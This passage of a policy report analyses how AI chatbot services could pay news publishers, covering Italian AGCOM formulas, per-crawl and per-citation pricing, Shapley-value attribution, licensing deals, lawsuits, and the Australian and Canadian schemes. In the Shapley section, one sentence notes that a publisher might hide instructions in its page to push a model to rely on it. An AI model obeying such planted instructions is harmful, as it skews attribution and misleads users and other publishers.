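Article 4 counts only the service's advertising revenue. A chatbot company funded only by subscriptions has none, so the formula gives a payment of zero however often its model uses the newspaper's articles. AGCOM must consider a service's business model when it calculates the revenue, but that hardly allows it to count subscriptions instead of advertising. AGCOM could change the regulation, which provides for revision in the light of experience.

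The same regulation has a second formula that would fit AI answer services better. For media monitoring companies, which sell clients collections of press articles, AGCOM starts from turnover and subtracts nothing for visits to the publisher's site, because the publisher's only benefit is the fee. Under the main licensing scheme for this market, the companies pay participating publishers a combined 8 per cent of turnover, which AGCOM treats as a minimum.

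Suppose a chatbot company earns €50 million from Italian subscribers, 4 per cent of its answers concern news, and 1 per cent of those draw on one newspaper. If revenue is proportional to the number of answers, €2 million comes from news and €20,000 from the newspaper. At the regional newspaper's rate of 50 per cent, and with no visits to subtract, the first formula would give the newspaper €10,000 if it counted subscriptions. The second would give all publishers 8 per cent of €2 million, or €160,000, of which the newspaper would receive €1,600. A legislator's choice between the two formulas would matter more than most of the arguments about points and criteria.

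AGCOM also leaves subscriptions out of what the publisher earns from visits, because it considers them too hard to trace. This helps the publisher when a search engine sends visits, since less is deducted from the payment, but not when a generated answer removes them. A newspaper that earned €50,000 in advertising and €200,000 in subscriptions from those visits loses €250,000, but at a rate of 70 per cent its payment rises by only €35,000, because only the lost advertising counts.

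AGCOM requires both sides to exclude revenue from uses that need no licence, such as links and very short extracts. If the Court of Justice follows Szpunar, revenue from answers that merely report an article's facts would also be excluded. Suppose only one answer in ten retells the articles closely enough to need permission. In the earlier example with few visits, the service's counted revenue falls from €1,000,000 to €100,000 and the counted revenue from visits falls from €50,000 to €5,000, so the payment falls from €665,000 to €66,500. Someone would also have to compare each answer with the article to decide whether it needs permission.

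AGCOM's definition of a very short extract leaves this gap open. It covers any portion of an article that still leaves readers needing to consult the whole, and AGCOM decided that Facebook posts with a picture and preview text were too informative to qualify. A sentence copied from the bridge article could also fail to qualify, but a sentence that a model writes from the facts is not a portion of the article.

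A search engine can connect an advertisement to the results on the page, and AGCOM expects it to calculate revenue from views and clicks. No such connection exists when a chatbot writes an answer from several articles. The company can divide the revenue equally among the articles, by their length, or by the number of links, and each method produces a different payment.

### What the service pays for

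Publishers and AI companies can avoid attributing revenue by pricing something they can count. The simplest option is a flat fee for a set period, regardless of how the service uses the articles. The alternatives are fees for each crawl, retrieval or citation.

Charging per crawl needs the least cooperation from the AI company, because the website controls access to the page. Cloudflare introduced such a system in 2025. The server can answer a crawler's request for a page with a price and the web's standard code for "payment required". If the crawler's operator accepts, the crawler repeats the request with an agreement to pay, the server sends the article, and Cloudflare collects the money. The system withholds the article from crawlers whose operators do not agree to pay, provided Cloudflare recognises them.

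Really Simple Licensing, a standard also from 2025, lets a website publish its licence terms in a machine-readable file and point to it from robots.txt. The terms can set a payment per crawl or for each answer in which a model uses the article. The file does not block crawlers, but it might help a publisher show that it has reserved its rights. PPC Land (2026) reports that IAB Europe, a trade body for online advertising, published its own technical framework for AI payments in September 2025.

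The units can give very different results for the same use. Suppose that in one month an AI service uses the bridge article in 10,000 answers, names the newspaper in 4,000 of them, and earns one cent in advertising from each answer. Suppose also that the newspaper is the only source for these answers.

| Unit | Invented price | Newspaper receives |
|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | €30 a month | €30 |
| Per crawl, if the service keeps a copy | 1 cent | 1 cent |
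| Per crawl, if the service fetches the page for each answer | 1 cent | €100 |
| Per retrieval | 0.3 cents | €30 |
| Per citation | 0.75 cents | €30 |
| Share of revenue | 30 per cent | €30 |

The two rows for crawling describe the same article, answers and price. The newspaper earns one cent if the service stores the page and €100 if it doesn't, a difference readers would never notice. A publisher that charges per crawl therefore needs either a contract that limits how long the service may keep its copy or a price high enough to cover all the answers the copy might supply.

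A price per retrieval follows use more closely, but only the AI company knows how many retrievals there were, so the newspaper depends on the company's records. A price per citation is easier to check from outside, but the service can save money by naming the newspaper less often, which would take away the credit as well as the fee. Developers already often get sourcing wrong, even without this financial incentive. A share of revenue lets the newspaper earn more if the service grows, but has all the difficulties of AGCOM's formula.

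A flat fee avoids this counting. The newspaper knows its income in advance, and the service can use the articles as much as it likes. Because use is unlimited, the fee can soon be out of date, particularly if the service is growing quickly. A contract could combine a guaranteed minimum with a charge for each retrieval above a set number, which would give the newspaper some protection but require more accounting.

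Payment per crawl also suits a newspaper that sells access to its facts and can effectively block crawlers that don't pay, because the price is the same whether the model produces a single sentence or a close retelling.

### Dividing one answer among its sources

If payment depends on revenue or use, and an answer has several sources, the parties need a way to divide the money. One approach is to test what each source adds, which the service can do for a newspaper's article by generating the answer again without it and seeing how much worse the answer gets.

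Suppose an answer about this week's bridge closure draws on three sources, and a grader scores each possible version out of 100. The newspaper has the engineers' report and the detour for ambulances, while a rival and a news agency report only the closing date and the reason. An answer from the newspaper alone scores 80, and one from the rival, the agency or both scores 40. Adding either of them to the newspaper raises the score to 90, because they have one detail it lacks, and adding the second makes no further difference. With no sources, the model has no information about the closure and scores 0.

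Removing one source at a time undervalues sources that provide the same information. Without the newspaper, the score falls from 90 to 40, so the newspaper contributed 50. Removing only the rival leaves the score at 90 because the agency has the same detail, and removing only the agency also leaves it at 90, so each is credited with nothing. The three contributions add up to 50, although the answer scored 90, and two sources that helped to answer the question would get no payment. Google's test has a similar problem, since a service loses little by dropping European newspapers if other sources can replace them.

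The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the gains of cooperation, deals with this by considering every order in which the sources could arrive. In each order, a source gets credit for what it adds to the sources before it, and its value is the average of that credit over all the orders.

| Order of arrival | Newspaper adds | Rival adds | Agency adds |
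|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper, rival, agency | 80 | 10 | 0 |
| Newspaper, agency, rival | 80 | 0 | 10 |
| Rival, newspaper, agency | 50 | 40 | 0 |
| Rival, agency, newspaper | 50 | 40 | 0 |
| Agency, newspaper, rival | 50 | 0 | 40 |
| Agency, rival, newspaper | 50 | 0 | 40 |
| Average | 60 | 15 | 15 |

The values now add up to 90. If the service sets aside 4.5 cents for the sources of this answer, the newspaper gets 3 cents and the others 0.75 cents each. In general, for a source *i* among *n* sources, the value is

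φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every group *S* of the other sources, |S| is the number of sources in the group, and *v* is the score of an answer written from it. The fraction is the share of all the orders in which exactly that group arrives before source *i*.

The full calculation is expensive because the service has to generate and grade an answer for every possible group of sources, including the empty group. Three sources form eight groups, ten form 1,024, and twenty form more than a million. If generating and grading one answer costs a tenth of a cent, the calculation for ten sources costs just over €1, for an answer that may earn one cent.

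To make the calculation cheaper, the service can use a random sample of the orders. For example, 100 orders of twenty sources need at most 2,000 graded answers. The result for any one answer is then less precise, but the errors should largely cancel out over many answers. Alternatively, the service can do the full calculation for one answer in 10,000 and pay publishers according to that sample, which would bring the average cost down to a hundredth of a cent. A small newspaper whose articles rarely come up might then be missing from the sample.

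Another shortcut is to treat sources that report the same thing as one. If the rival and the agency form a single group, the newspaper gets 65 points and the group gets 25, or 12.5 for each member. The calculation needs fewer answers, but the newspaper's value rises by five points though its reporting is the same. A publisher would have good reason to ask how the service decides which articles are alike.

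Publishers could also manipulate the result. Suppose the rival puts its story on a second website that it owns, and the service retrieves both copies. The full calculation now has three interchangeable sources, each of which gets about 10.8. The rival collects 21.7 for its two copies, up from 15, while the newspaper drops to 57.5 and the agency to 10.8. Grouping keeps the newspaper at 65, but the rival still gains at the agency's expense unless the service also checks who owns each site. A publisher might also hide instructions in its page that push the model to rely on that page.

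The AI company can manipulate the calculation more than any publisher can, because it chooses how answers are scored. Scoring for short, correct answers gives the closing date a high value, while scoring for detail favours the newspaper's account of the ambulances. Neither method measures whether the model reused the newspaper's expression, so a newspaper can receive most of the Shapley-based payment for an answer that needs no licence under Szpunar's test.

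The number of points the sources share also depends on the model's score without them, which was 0 here because the bridge closure was new. For a question about why the bridge was built, a model trained on the newspaper's archive might score 70 before it retrieved anything, leaving at most 30 points for the sources to share. The better a model has learned from a publisher's old articles, the less those articles seem to be worth when the service retrieves them.

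## What publishers have been paid, and for what

AGCOM's formula has set the price in only a few disputes. Publishers have negotiated many more contracts privately, some based on the press-publisher right and others with AI developers, and most of the prices are secret. Everything-PR's *Publisher AI Licensing Deals* (2026), a tracker kept by a public relations firm, gives a dollar figure for only about one deal in five, mainly those of the largest publishers. The known prices are therefore a poor guide to what an ordinary newspaper can expect.

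### Payments under the press-publisher right

The best-documented contract is one of the first, a framework for paying French newspapers that Google and their association, APIG, announced in January 2021. According to documents Reuters saw the following month, Google would pay $22 million a year for three years to 121 national and local titles, and another $10 million in return for their promise not to sue it over copyright during that time. The promise not to sue therefore accounted for about 13 per cent of the $76 million total.

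The average title would have received about $180,000 a year, but *Le Monde* was to get $1.3 million and *La Voix de la Haute-Marne*, a local newspaper in eastern France, $13,741. Google and APIG signed a new agreement in March 2022, after the French competition authority fined Google for how it had negotiated.

Google also offered licences elsewhere in the EU, for extracts and pictures beyond what Article 15 lets it use without a licence. By May 2022 it had signed up more than 300 publications in six countries, Reuters reported. In Germany it pays Corint Media €3.2 million a year while the arbitration continues. In Denmark, publishers negotiate through a single body, DPCMO, which reached agreements with Google and Microsoft in 2023.

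Less is public about the sums in more recent French contracts. La Lettre's *Ouest-France noue un accord avec Microsoft sur les droits voisins* (2026) reports that the regional newspaper group Ouest-France has licensed its press-publisher right to Microsoft for four years, with retroactive effect. In August, after nearly 300 French titles had complained to the competition authority about AI summaries, Google said it had changed how it pays the press, according to Journal du Net's *Google annonce avoir modifié sa méthode de rémunération de la presse* (2026).

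Meta's French payments ended in January 2025 and had not resumed when the competition authority ordered new talks in July 2026. The next round may go differently, because on 19 November the French parliament adopted the bill that gives the regulator Arcom a role. Boero (2026), in *Droits voisins*, reports that Arcom will be able to demand data, set the payment and impose sanctions. If Arcom tries to impose a price, platforms can cite Szpunar's opinion in the Belgian case to challenge it.

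Journalists' shares of this money vary widely because Article 15 entitles authors only to an "appropriate" share. German law gives them at least a third, and Italian law gives them between 2 and 5 per cent. In France, publishers and journalists' representatives agree on the figure. *Le Monde*'s chief executive, Louis Dreyfus, has said that the newspaper shares a quarter of this income, and of its income from AI contracts, with its journalists. A quarter of the $1.3 million from 2021 would be $325,000, or $650 a year for each journalist, assuming a round figure of 500 journalists. At the Italian rates, each would receive between $52 and $130.

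### What AI developers have bought

The table covers the contracts with AI developers whose terms are best known. It draws on Everything-PR and on *Who's suing AI and who's signing* (2026), a running list by the British trade publication Press Gazette. "Not stated" means that public descriptions don't mention the point, though the contract may. Most of the sums come from press reports that the companies have not confirmed.

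| Publisher and buyer | Signed, and for how long | Training | Use in answers | Links | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Associated Press, OpenAI | July 2023, two years | Yes, archive from 1985 | Not stated | Not stated | Not disclosed |
| Axel Springer, OpenAI | December 2023, three years | Yes | Yes, including paywalled articles | Yes | About $13 million a year |
| *Le Monde*, OpenAI | March 2024, five years | Yes | Summaries | Yes | Not disclosed |
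| *Financial Times*, OpenAI | April 2024 | Probably | Yes | Yes | $5 to 10 million a year |
| News Corp, OpenAI | May 2024, five years | To "enhance its products" | Yes | Not stated | Over $250 million in total |
| Agence France-Presse, Mistral | January 2025, several years | Not stated | Yes | Not stated | Not disclosed |
| *Le Monde*, Perplexity | May 2025 | No | Yes | Yes, for every article used | Not disclosed |
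| *The New York Times*, Amazon | May 2025 | Yes | Summaries and short excerpts | Yes | $20 to 25 million a year |
| Gannett, Perplexity | July 2025 | Not stated | Yes | Not stated | Share of advertising revenue |
| People Inc., Microsoft | November 2025 | Not stated | Yes | Not stated | By use |
| Reach, Amazon | March 2026 | Unclear | Yes | Not stated | By use |
| News Corp, Meta | March 2026, at least three years | Yes | Yes | Not stated | Up to $50 million a year |
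| Groupe Figaro, OpenAI | November 2026 | Not stated | Summaries and excerpts | Yes | Not disclosed |

The wording on training can be vague. OpenAI's *A landmark multi-year global partnership with News Corp* (2024) says the company may show News Corp's articles in answers and use them to enhance its products, which Press Gazette takes to include its language models. OpenAI's Figaro announcement is narrower and describes summaries and excerpts of current and archive articles, with links to the originals.

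*Le Monde* let OpenAI train on its articles in 2024 but excluded training from its contract with Perplexity a year later. Rob Kelly, who has logged 99 licensing deals, sees the same shift away from training across the market, according to The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026). A developer needs an archive only once for training, whereas an answer service needs new articles every day. But Meta's contract with News Corp covers training, and MediaPost's *Google Looks To Reportedly Broaden Publisher Licensing Deals* (2026) describes Google seeking permissions that would include it.

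Payment has moved from fixed sums towards payment for use. Digiday's *News Corp explores multi-LLM licensing playbook* attributes this to publishers realising that AI companies depend on fresh articles for retrieval. It adds that neither side has wanted exclusive contracts, so the same article can be sold several times. Reach, which publishes the *Mirror* and many British regional newspapers, told its staff that its contract with Amazon was not a flat fee for universal access. The risk of payment for use is that a publisher cannot predict its income. Pachal (2026), in *AI answers run on a library nobody is paying for*, cites research by the software firm AirOps on more than 548,000 pages, which found that only about 15 per cent of what ChatGPT retrieves appears in its answers. Under a contract that pays for use in the answer, publishers earn nothing from the other 85 per cent, even if some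 of those pages helped the model to interpret the question.

Many contracts also promise links, but a link in a chatbot brings fewer visits than one on a search page. Davies and Guaglione (2026), in *Paywall violation 'eviscerates' fair use defense*, report that, according to Microsoft's own records, click-through rates for the websites of *The New York Times* and the *Daily News* were 83 to 93 per cent lower in its chatbot Copilot than in Bing. At those rates, if a set of links brought 100 visits from Bing, the same number of links in Copilot would bring between 7 and 17. Some of the gap may arise because people use the two products for different purposes.

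A licence might instead bring more citations. In June 2026, news pages from publishers with OpenAI contracts averaged 10.2 citations each on ChatGPT, and pages from other publishers 6.9, according to *OpenAI-licensed publishers got 48% more ChatGPT citations in June, study finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). OpenAI tends to sign well-known publishers, which ChatGPT might cite more often anyway. But if fame were the whole explanation, publishers with Google or Perplexity contracts should have had a comparable advantage on those companies' services, and they did not. Southern's report that OpenAI's index serves licensed and unlicensed sites alike is evidence against a licence effect. The licence may affect which of the retrieved pages the model cites, or it may do nothing.

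The largest deals are worth less to publishers than their headline totals suggest. News Corp's deal with OpenAI, at $250 million over five years, comes to $50 million a year for dozens of titles on three continents. The *Wall Street Journal*, which News Corp owns, reported that the total included credits for OpenAI's technology as well as cash. Amazon's payment to *The New York Times* is about 1 per cent of the newspaper's revenue. Future, a British magazine publisher, described its 2024 contract with OpenAI as "not financially material".

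### Which contracts are still running

If the reported lengths are right, OpenAI's contracts with News Corp and *Le Monde* run until 2029. The Associated Press signed for two years in July 2023, so its original term has ended. Axel Springer's three-year contract ends in December 2026.

Future renewed its contract with OpenAI two years after signing the first, according to *OpenAI and Future renew strategic partnership on specialist content* (2026), dated 3 December. The first contract brought Future little money, so the company must either have got better terms, value its place in ChatGPT's answers, or think a small payment is better than none. Press Gazette and Everything-PR give prices for first contracts but not for renewals, so it is too early to know whether developers will pay more or less the second time. The nearest precedent is discouraging for publishers, because Meta's opening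 offer to APIG for a second French agreement was far below the first agreement.

OpenAI has kept signing news companies, although some publishers think the market has closed. Pachal quotes a publishing executive who said that talks with AI companies had all but stopped, and a media consultant, Katya Gorchinskaya, who thinks the market for deals with model developers is effectively shut. Three weeks after his article, OpenAI signed the media division of the luxury group LVMH, which owns *Les Echos* and *Le Parisien*, and then Groupe Figaro. The slowdown may still be real for publishers that no AI company has approached yet.

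### Lawsuits as a reason to pay

American publishers have no press-publisher right and rely on copyright. AI companies claim fair use, an exception that lets a US court excuse copying after weighing four factors, including the effect on the market for the original. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft on 27 December 2023, after nine months of negotiations. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the newspaper and the other news plaintiffs assert rights in 10.8 million works, and that in early November they were waiting for a summary judgment, a ruling without a full trial. Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case* reports that the US government has sided with OpenAI on training.

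The sums at stake are large because American courts can award damages without proof of loss. For each work registered in time, the minimum is normally $750 and the maximum for wilful infringement is $150,000. If all 10.8 million works qualified, the minimum would total $8.1 billion. The actual figure would probably be much lower, since a court might treat a batch of articles as one work. Still, a 1 per cent chance of paying $8.1 billion has an expected cost of $81 million, more than any news publisher is known to receive from a single AI company in a year.

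A licence removes only one publisher's claims, however, and it may strengthen everyone else's, because each contract is evidence that a market for licences exists and that unlicensed copying harms it. In June 2025 two federal judges in California, William Alsup and Vince Chhabria, refused to count lost fees for training licences as such harm. Their rulings reduced the risk to AI companies both of signing licences and of going without them.

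Retrieval is legally riskier for AI companies than training. On 29 October, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, asked to file a brief supporting neither side in the *Times* case. According to Rijo, the foundation thinks that training the models behind ChatGPT was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably is not. The newly public evidence is also mostly about answers. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, called OpenAI's products "largely substitutive" in an internal message quoted by Davies and Guaglione, and substitution directly affects the market for the original.

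Courts have only partly addressed what AI companies must pay publishers for. In August 2025 a New York judge refused to dismiss the case that Dow Jones, a News Corp subsidiary, and the *New York Post* had brought against Perplexity. The ruling concerned whether a New York court could hear the case and did not decide whether retrieving articles infringes copyright. That November another New York judge let publishers pursue their claim that summaries by the Canadian company Cohere were close enough to their articles to infringe copyright. When CNN sued Perplexity in May 2026, the company replied, "You can't copyright facts." American judges therefore have to draw much the same line between facts and expression as the Court of Justice does in Like Company.

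At least one lawsuit led to a contract. The Brazilian newspaper *Folha de S.Paulo* sued OpenAI in August 2025 and settled in May 2026 for a commercial deal that gives ChatGPT its articles in real time. Everything-PR quotes News Corp's chief executive, Robert Thomson, as saying in November that his company would try to get AI companies to pay, or "we'll sue you". But the Associated Press and Axel Springer signed with OpenAI before *The New York Times* sued, so fear of that case alone cannot explain the early contracts, though OpenAI may have expected such lawsuits.

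### Fresh news and goodwill

The need for current articles, rather than fear of lawsuits, explains some contracts. Mistral bought access to Agence France-Presse's full output in six languages so that its chatbot could answer questions about the news. Everything-PR cites an unconfirmed report that Anthropic has agreed to use the Associated Press's live election results, which would be Anthropic's first contract with a news publisher. Both agencies supply text quickly, in bulk and in a regular format, which a crawler would have trouble matching.

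The same need is little help to a publisher whose pages are openly accessible. In 2024 Mumsnet, a British parenting forum with more than six billion words on its site, offered OpenAI a licence. Its founder, Justine Roberts, said OpenAI was more interested in datasets "not easily accessible online". Axel Springer's contract, by contrast, includes articles behind its paywalls.

AI companies can also buy articles from data brokers instead of publishers. Pachal says these brokers crawl the web and sell what they collect, and that one of them, Exa, charges $1 for 1,000 pages of full text. If an AI company bought the Portuguese newspaper's bridge article 10,000 times at that price, the broker would earn $10 and the newspaper would earn nothing. In November 2026 *The New York Times* and three other newspapers sued Brave, which runs a browser and a search engine, alleging that it scraped news and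 sold it to AI companies. If the newspapers lose, AI companies will have less need for contracts with publishers.

Some payments look more like attempts to win goodwill. Google promised at least $1 billion to publishers worldwide under Showcase, which many people saw as a lobbying measure, according to Press Gazette. Google announced its first AI contracts with a group of publishers in December 2025, the month the European Commission opened its investigation. Press Gazette says these were not licensing deals, though they are believed to include cash for wider rights to display articles. By October 2026 the programme had grown to 400 publications, according to Google's *400 publications are now partnering with us on our News AI pilot* (2026). BNN Bloomberg's *CNN, Axios and other publishers join Google's AI news program* (2026) describes the new members as licensing their content for generative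 AI features, and MediaPost's *Google Pays News Publishers For Content, Expands AI Pilot* (2026) says Google acknowledged paying for the delivery and use of articles to develop those features.

Lecaussin (2026) argues in an opinion article, *Google paie 400 titres de presse et augmente les liens*, that these payments are worth more than fifteen years of litigation because no law required them. Google does pay publishers in countries with no press-publisher right. But it was also under investigation, and a company that pays without being obliged to can stop when it likes.

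In October 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft funded grants for five American newsrooms to hire people for AI projects. Two of the five, *The Seattle Times* and *Newsday*, sued both companies in September 2026.

The threat of litigation probably best explains which publishers get the large sums, since News Corp and *The New York Times* can afford to sue for years. Demand for fresh news more likely explains what the newer contracts cover. These explanations are inferred from the timing and terms of the deals, because the public doesn't know the AI companies' motives.

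### Comparing Europe with the United States

The largest known payments went to American companies, which lack the press-publisher right that European publishers have. This shows that AI companies will sign contracts with publishers that don't have the right. The United Kingdom never adopted Article 15, but the *Financial Times* and *The Guardian* still signed with OpenAI.

The comparison does not show that the right is worthless. American publishers write in English for a large market, and several own vast archives. They can also threaten to seek damages of a kind that European courts don't award. A European court would normally base damages on the publisher's loss or the licence fee it could have charged, so a company that uses articles without permission may end up paying roughly what a licence would have cost, plus legal fees. That gives it little reason to buy a licence first.

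The contracts also mix the two legal systems. Axel Springer is German, but its contract with OpenAI includes the American titles Politico and Business Insider. *Le Monde* licensed its copyright and its press-publisher right to the same buyer at once, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the price was for each. French publishers are currently getting new contracts, but so are Indian ones. OpenAI signed LVMH's media division on 16 November and Groupe Figaro on 18 November, soon after Szpunar's opinion of 3 November in Like Company and just before the French law passed. Such contracts usually take months to negotiate, so the dates are weak evidence that either event led to the contracts.

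Facebook News allows a fairer comparison because Meta ran it in both the United States and France. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2022 that Meta would not renew its payments to American publishers, which had included more than $20 million a year for *The New York Times*. When the payments ended, those publishers had no claim to more. Meta also closed the product in France and later stopped paying, but there the press-publisher right gave publishers grounds to complain and, together with competition law, led to an order to negotiate.

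### Publishers without a contract

A publisher that is neither very large nor a news agency has little chance of a direct contract. The Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, quotes Madhav Chinnappa, a former Google executive, as saying that OpenAI appears to sign one publisher per country, usually the largest. This fits the bargaining example, in which rivals that report the same facts lower each other's price. Once a service has a country's leading newspaper, a second newspaper adds less. France is now an exception, since OpenAI has contracts with three publishing groups there, but all three are national and based in Paris.

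Language and country seem to affect the price too. Everything-PR lists unconfirmed payments of about $5 million a year to the publisher of *The Times of India* and $3 million to the Indian Express Group, which are two of the biggest news companies in a country of 1.4 billion people. Local newspapers may get help instead of money. Village Media, a Canadian publisher of local news sites, received funding, software credits and technical support from OpenAI, with no cash price reported. The American news company Axios got funding to open four local newsrooms, which at least pays for reporting.

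More than 30 other local publishers in the United States, with about 400 titles, sued OpenAI and Microsoft together in June 2026. The Portuguese newspaper could hardly join a case like that, because its two-year right under Article 15 would expire while it waited and it has no prospect of American damages.

### Licensing together

Collective licensing means that many publishers grant permission through one organisation, which then shares out the money. Suppose three newspapers report the bridge closure, and a service would gain €10,000 a year from having the story, whichever newspaper supplied it. Suppose also that none of the newspapers would lose visits by licensing. If each negotiates alone, the service can turn any one of them down and use the other two, so none can charge anything. If all three negotiate together, the service has no other source. The service and the newspapers split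 the gain equally, so the newspapers get €5,000, or about €1,667 each.

If a newspaper outside a licensing group licenses the same story for free, the group's price falls to zero. VG Media's members had this problem in 2014, when rivals that had accepted Google's terms kept their extracts. A group therefore needs to include nearly every publisher in its market or offer articles that nobody else has. Publishers that license jointly also cannot charge for facts that a service may lawfully report from open pages.

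Publishers outside the largest groups still save a lot by negotiating together. In the United States, the News/Media Alliance, a trade body, agreed a licence in March 2026 with Bria, which builds AI systems for businesses. The Alliance's roughly 2,200 members can choose to join, and Bria gives half the revenue to the publishers whose articles its product uses. The Alliance has a similar arrangement with ProRata, whose answer engine Gist also pays out half its revenue. Half is a generous rate, but it yields little when the company's revenue is small. If Bria's product earned $10 million a year from licensed articles (an invented figure) and every member joined, the average payment would be about $2,270 a year.

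The companies that earn the most from generated answers have been more reluctant to negotiate. Danish publishers bargain collectively through DPCMO, which keeps companies from playing them off against each other, but this was not enough when DPCMO asked OpenAI to negotiate. According to Press Gazette, OpenAI declined to enter meaningful talks and then refused to meet a government-appointed mediator, and in February 2026 DPCMO said it would go to court.

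A looser form of cooperation, the publisher coalition SPUR, has grown faster. More than 40 organisations, including *The New York Times*, Agence France-Presse and *The Economist*, joined it in October (Stanciuc, 2026, *NYT, AFP and Economist join SPUR coalition on AI use of news*). *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR* (Tobitt, 2026) describes its aim as common standards for AI licences. Standard terms on links, records of use and storage would help small newspapers that cannot pay lawyers to draft them. Members would still have to negotiate prices separately, since competition law generally forbids rivals to fix prices together outside an authorised body such as a collecting society.

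Large publishers have less reason to join a collective. News Corp can get $50 million a year on its own from one buyer, and a common pot would probably give it less. Without large publishers, the collective would lack the articles that AI companies most want, but if they join, they will expect the money to be divided in their favour, as it was in France in 2021. The Portuguese newspaper might then be paid for the first time, but at the smallest French title's rate it would receive less than $14,000 a year, which would not pay for one reporter.

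## Payment schemes that do not depend on permission

A right to refuse permission earns a publisher little if no AI company needs its work. The law can instead make certain companies pay whether or not the publisher could have stopped them from using its work. Spain's 2014 compulsory fee applied only to services that showed extracts of news, so Google could avoid it by closing Google News in Spain. Australia and Canada later had the same problem with Meta. Australia has now adopted a charge that a company can owe even if it shows no news, and legislators and officials elsewhere have proposed schemes written for AI.

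### Australia's bargaining code

Australia's parliament passed the News Media Bargaining Code in February 2021. The code lets the Treasurer designate a platform, which must then bargain with registered news businesses over the news that the platform makes available. If they cannot agree, each side submits a final offer and arbitrators choose one of the two. An extreme offer is likely to lose, so both sides have a reason to make moderate offers. The code does not rely on copyright, and a publisher need not show that it could have prohibited the platform from using its news.

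While parliament was considering the code, Facebook removed news for Australian users for about a week. It restored the news after the government agreed to amendments, as the News Media Coalition's *Australia leads in forcing big tech to help fund the news sector* recounts. Google and Facebook then signed contracts with publishers, and the Treasurer designated neither company. State of Digital Publishing, a trade website, values the contracts at A$200 million to A$250 million a year. The companies still chose whom to pay, and Facebook did not sign a contract with SBS, a national public broadcaster.

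In 2024 Meta said it would not renew its contracts. The Treasurer could have designated Meta, but the company could have avoided the code by removing news from its services, as it had done in Canada. The Australian Government's *Support for Australian journalism passes parliament* calls this a loophole and presents a new law, the News Bargaining Incentive, as the way to close it.

### A charge that applies without any news

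Australia's news bargaining incentive is a charge of 2.75 per cent on a company's Australian digital advertising revenue. According to the ATO's *News bargaining incentive*, it took effect on 27 August 2026 and applies from the 2025–26 financial year. KPMG's *Australia* (2026) says it applies only to groups that earn more than A$250 million from such advertising and run either a social network with over 5 million monthly users in Australia or a search engine with over 10 million. *Meta, Google, TikTok, and LinkedIn now face an Australian news law* (Stan, 2026) lists those four companies as covered.

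A company can reduce the charge to nothing by paying publishers. Each dollar it pays to a large news group takes A$1.50 off the charge, and each dollar to a small or medium one takes off A$2.00. It needs contracts with at least eight groups, and no group can account for more than a quarter of the charge. The table shows the choices for a hypothetical company with A$1 billion in advertising revenue.

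| Choice | Cost to the company |
|---|---|
| Sign no contracts and pay the charge | A$27.5 million |
| Cancel the charge with contracts with large groups | A$18.3 million |
| Cancel the charge with contracts with small and medium groups | A$13.8 million |

In Australia, a company that gains nothing from news would still save at least A$9 million by signing deals with publishers. Google's alternative to a deal there is a tax bill, so the total it pays no longer depends on what news is worth to it. The scheme therefore avoids the main weakness of Article 15 in a negotiation with Google, which found in its own experiment that it would lose almost no revenue by dropping European newspapers.

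The government chose that total. In an April interview published by Treasury Ministers (2026), Assistant Treasurer Daniel Mulino said the rate, then 2.25 per cent of all Australian revenue, should lead to contracts worth about as much as those signed under the 2021 code. Parliament later narrowed the base to advertising revenue and raised the rate.

Individual publishers gain less bargaining power than the industry does. A company can meet the requirement by signing contracts with any eight groups, so it can turn down a newspaper that asks for too much. Four contracts at the cap would cancel the whole charge, and KPMG mentions no minimum size for the other four.

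If a company pays the charge instead, the money goes into a fund for publishers. Maguire (2026), in *Australian parliament approves $215m tax on Big Tech to fund news*, reports that the charge is expected to raise up to $215m a year. According to a commentary from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026), the government will split a tenth of the fund equally between the news agency Australian Associated Press and grants for very small organisations. The rest will go to registered publishers in proportion to their editorial staff, with each worker at a smaller or regional business counting as 1.2.

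Suppose the fund holds A$100 million and the applicants' weighted staff come to 5,000. The fund then pays A$18,000 per weighted worker, and a regional newspaper with twelve editorial staff receives about A$259,000. The newspaper would receive the same sum if nobody had read or reused its articles, but it must keep its staff numbers up for the following year. If the platforms sign enough contracts, however, the fund will be empty, which is why UTS concludes that "the power hasn't really shifted".

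Most chatbots probably fall outside Australia's news bargaining law. According to the law firm JWS's *Changes to Australia's news media bargaining laws* (2026), a search service cannot be one that relies solely or primarily on large language models, though a search engine may use them to summarise or interpret its results. KPMG describes a narrower exclusion, for AI services that answer without searching the internet. ChatGPT would be excluded on JWS's reading but might not be on KPMG's, because it does search the internet. UTS had already called the omission of companies like OpenAI from the draft highly significant.

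Google's revenue from advertisements beside AI Overviews counts on either reading. AI Mode is harder to classify because a model writes the main answer, and the law may treat it as part of Google Search or as a separate service.

### Canada's fund

Canada's Online News Act of 2023 borrowed Australia's system of bargaining and final-offer arbitration. It applied to any platform that met its criteria, whereas the Australian code applies only to platforms that a minister designates. Meta blocked news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada that summer and has not restored it. The company now says a return is "very likely", according to MobileSyrup's *Meta says news 'very likely' to return to its platforms in Canada* (2026).

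Google negotiated an exemption from bargaining. The Government of Canada's *Question Period Note* says that Google agreed to pay C$100 million a year, indexed to inflation, and that the regulator, the CRTC, exempted it for five years on 28 October 2024. A non-profit body, the Canadian Journalism Collective, distributes the money, and in the first year it paid more than C$96 million to 459 news businesses, an average of about C$209,000. The CRTC's *Secretary General Letter addressed to Sarah Miller* confirms that no mandatory bargaining is taking place, so the bargaining law has in effect become a fixed contribution from one company.

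In *News outlets received $60M under Online News Act*, Legree (2026) reports that the collective paid out C$60 million before verifying any applications, and that officials are trying to recover some of it. Large publishers also do well from the fund. In the opinion article *Postmedia Piggies Are Hogging The Funding Trough*, Mastracci (2026) puts the latest payment to the newspaper chain Postmedia at C$10.2 million, about a tenth of what Google pays in a year.

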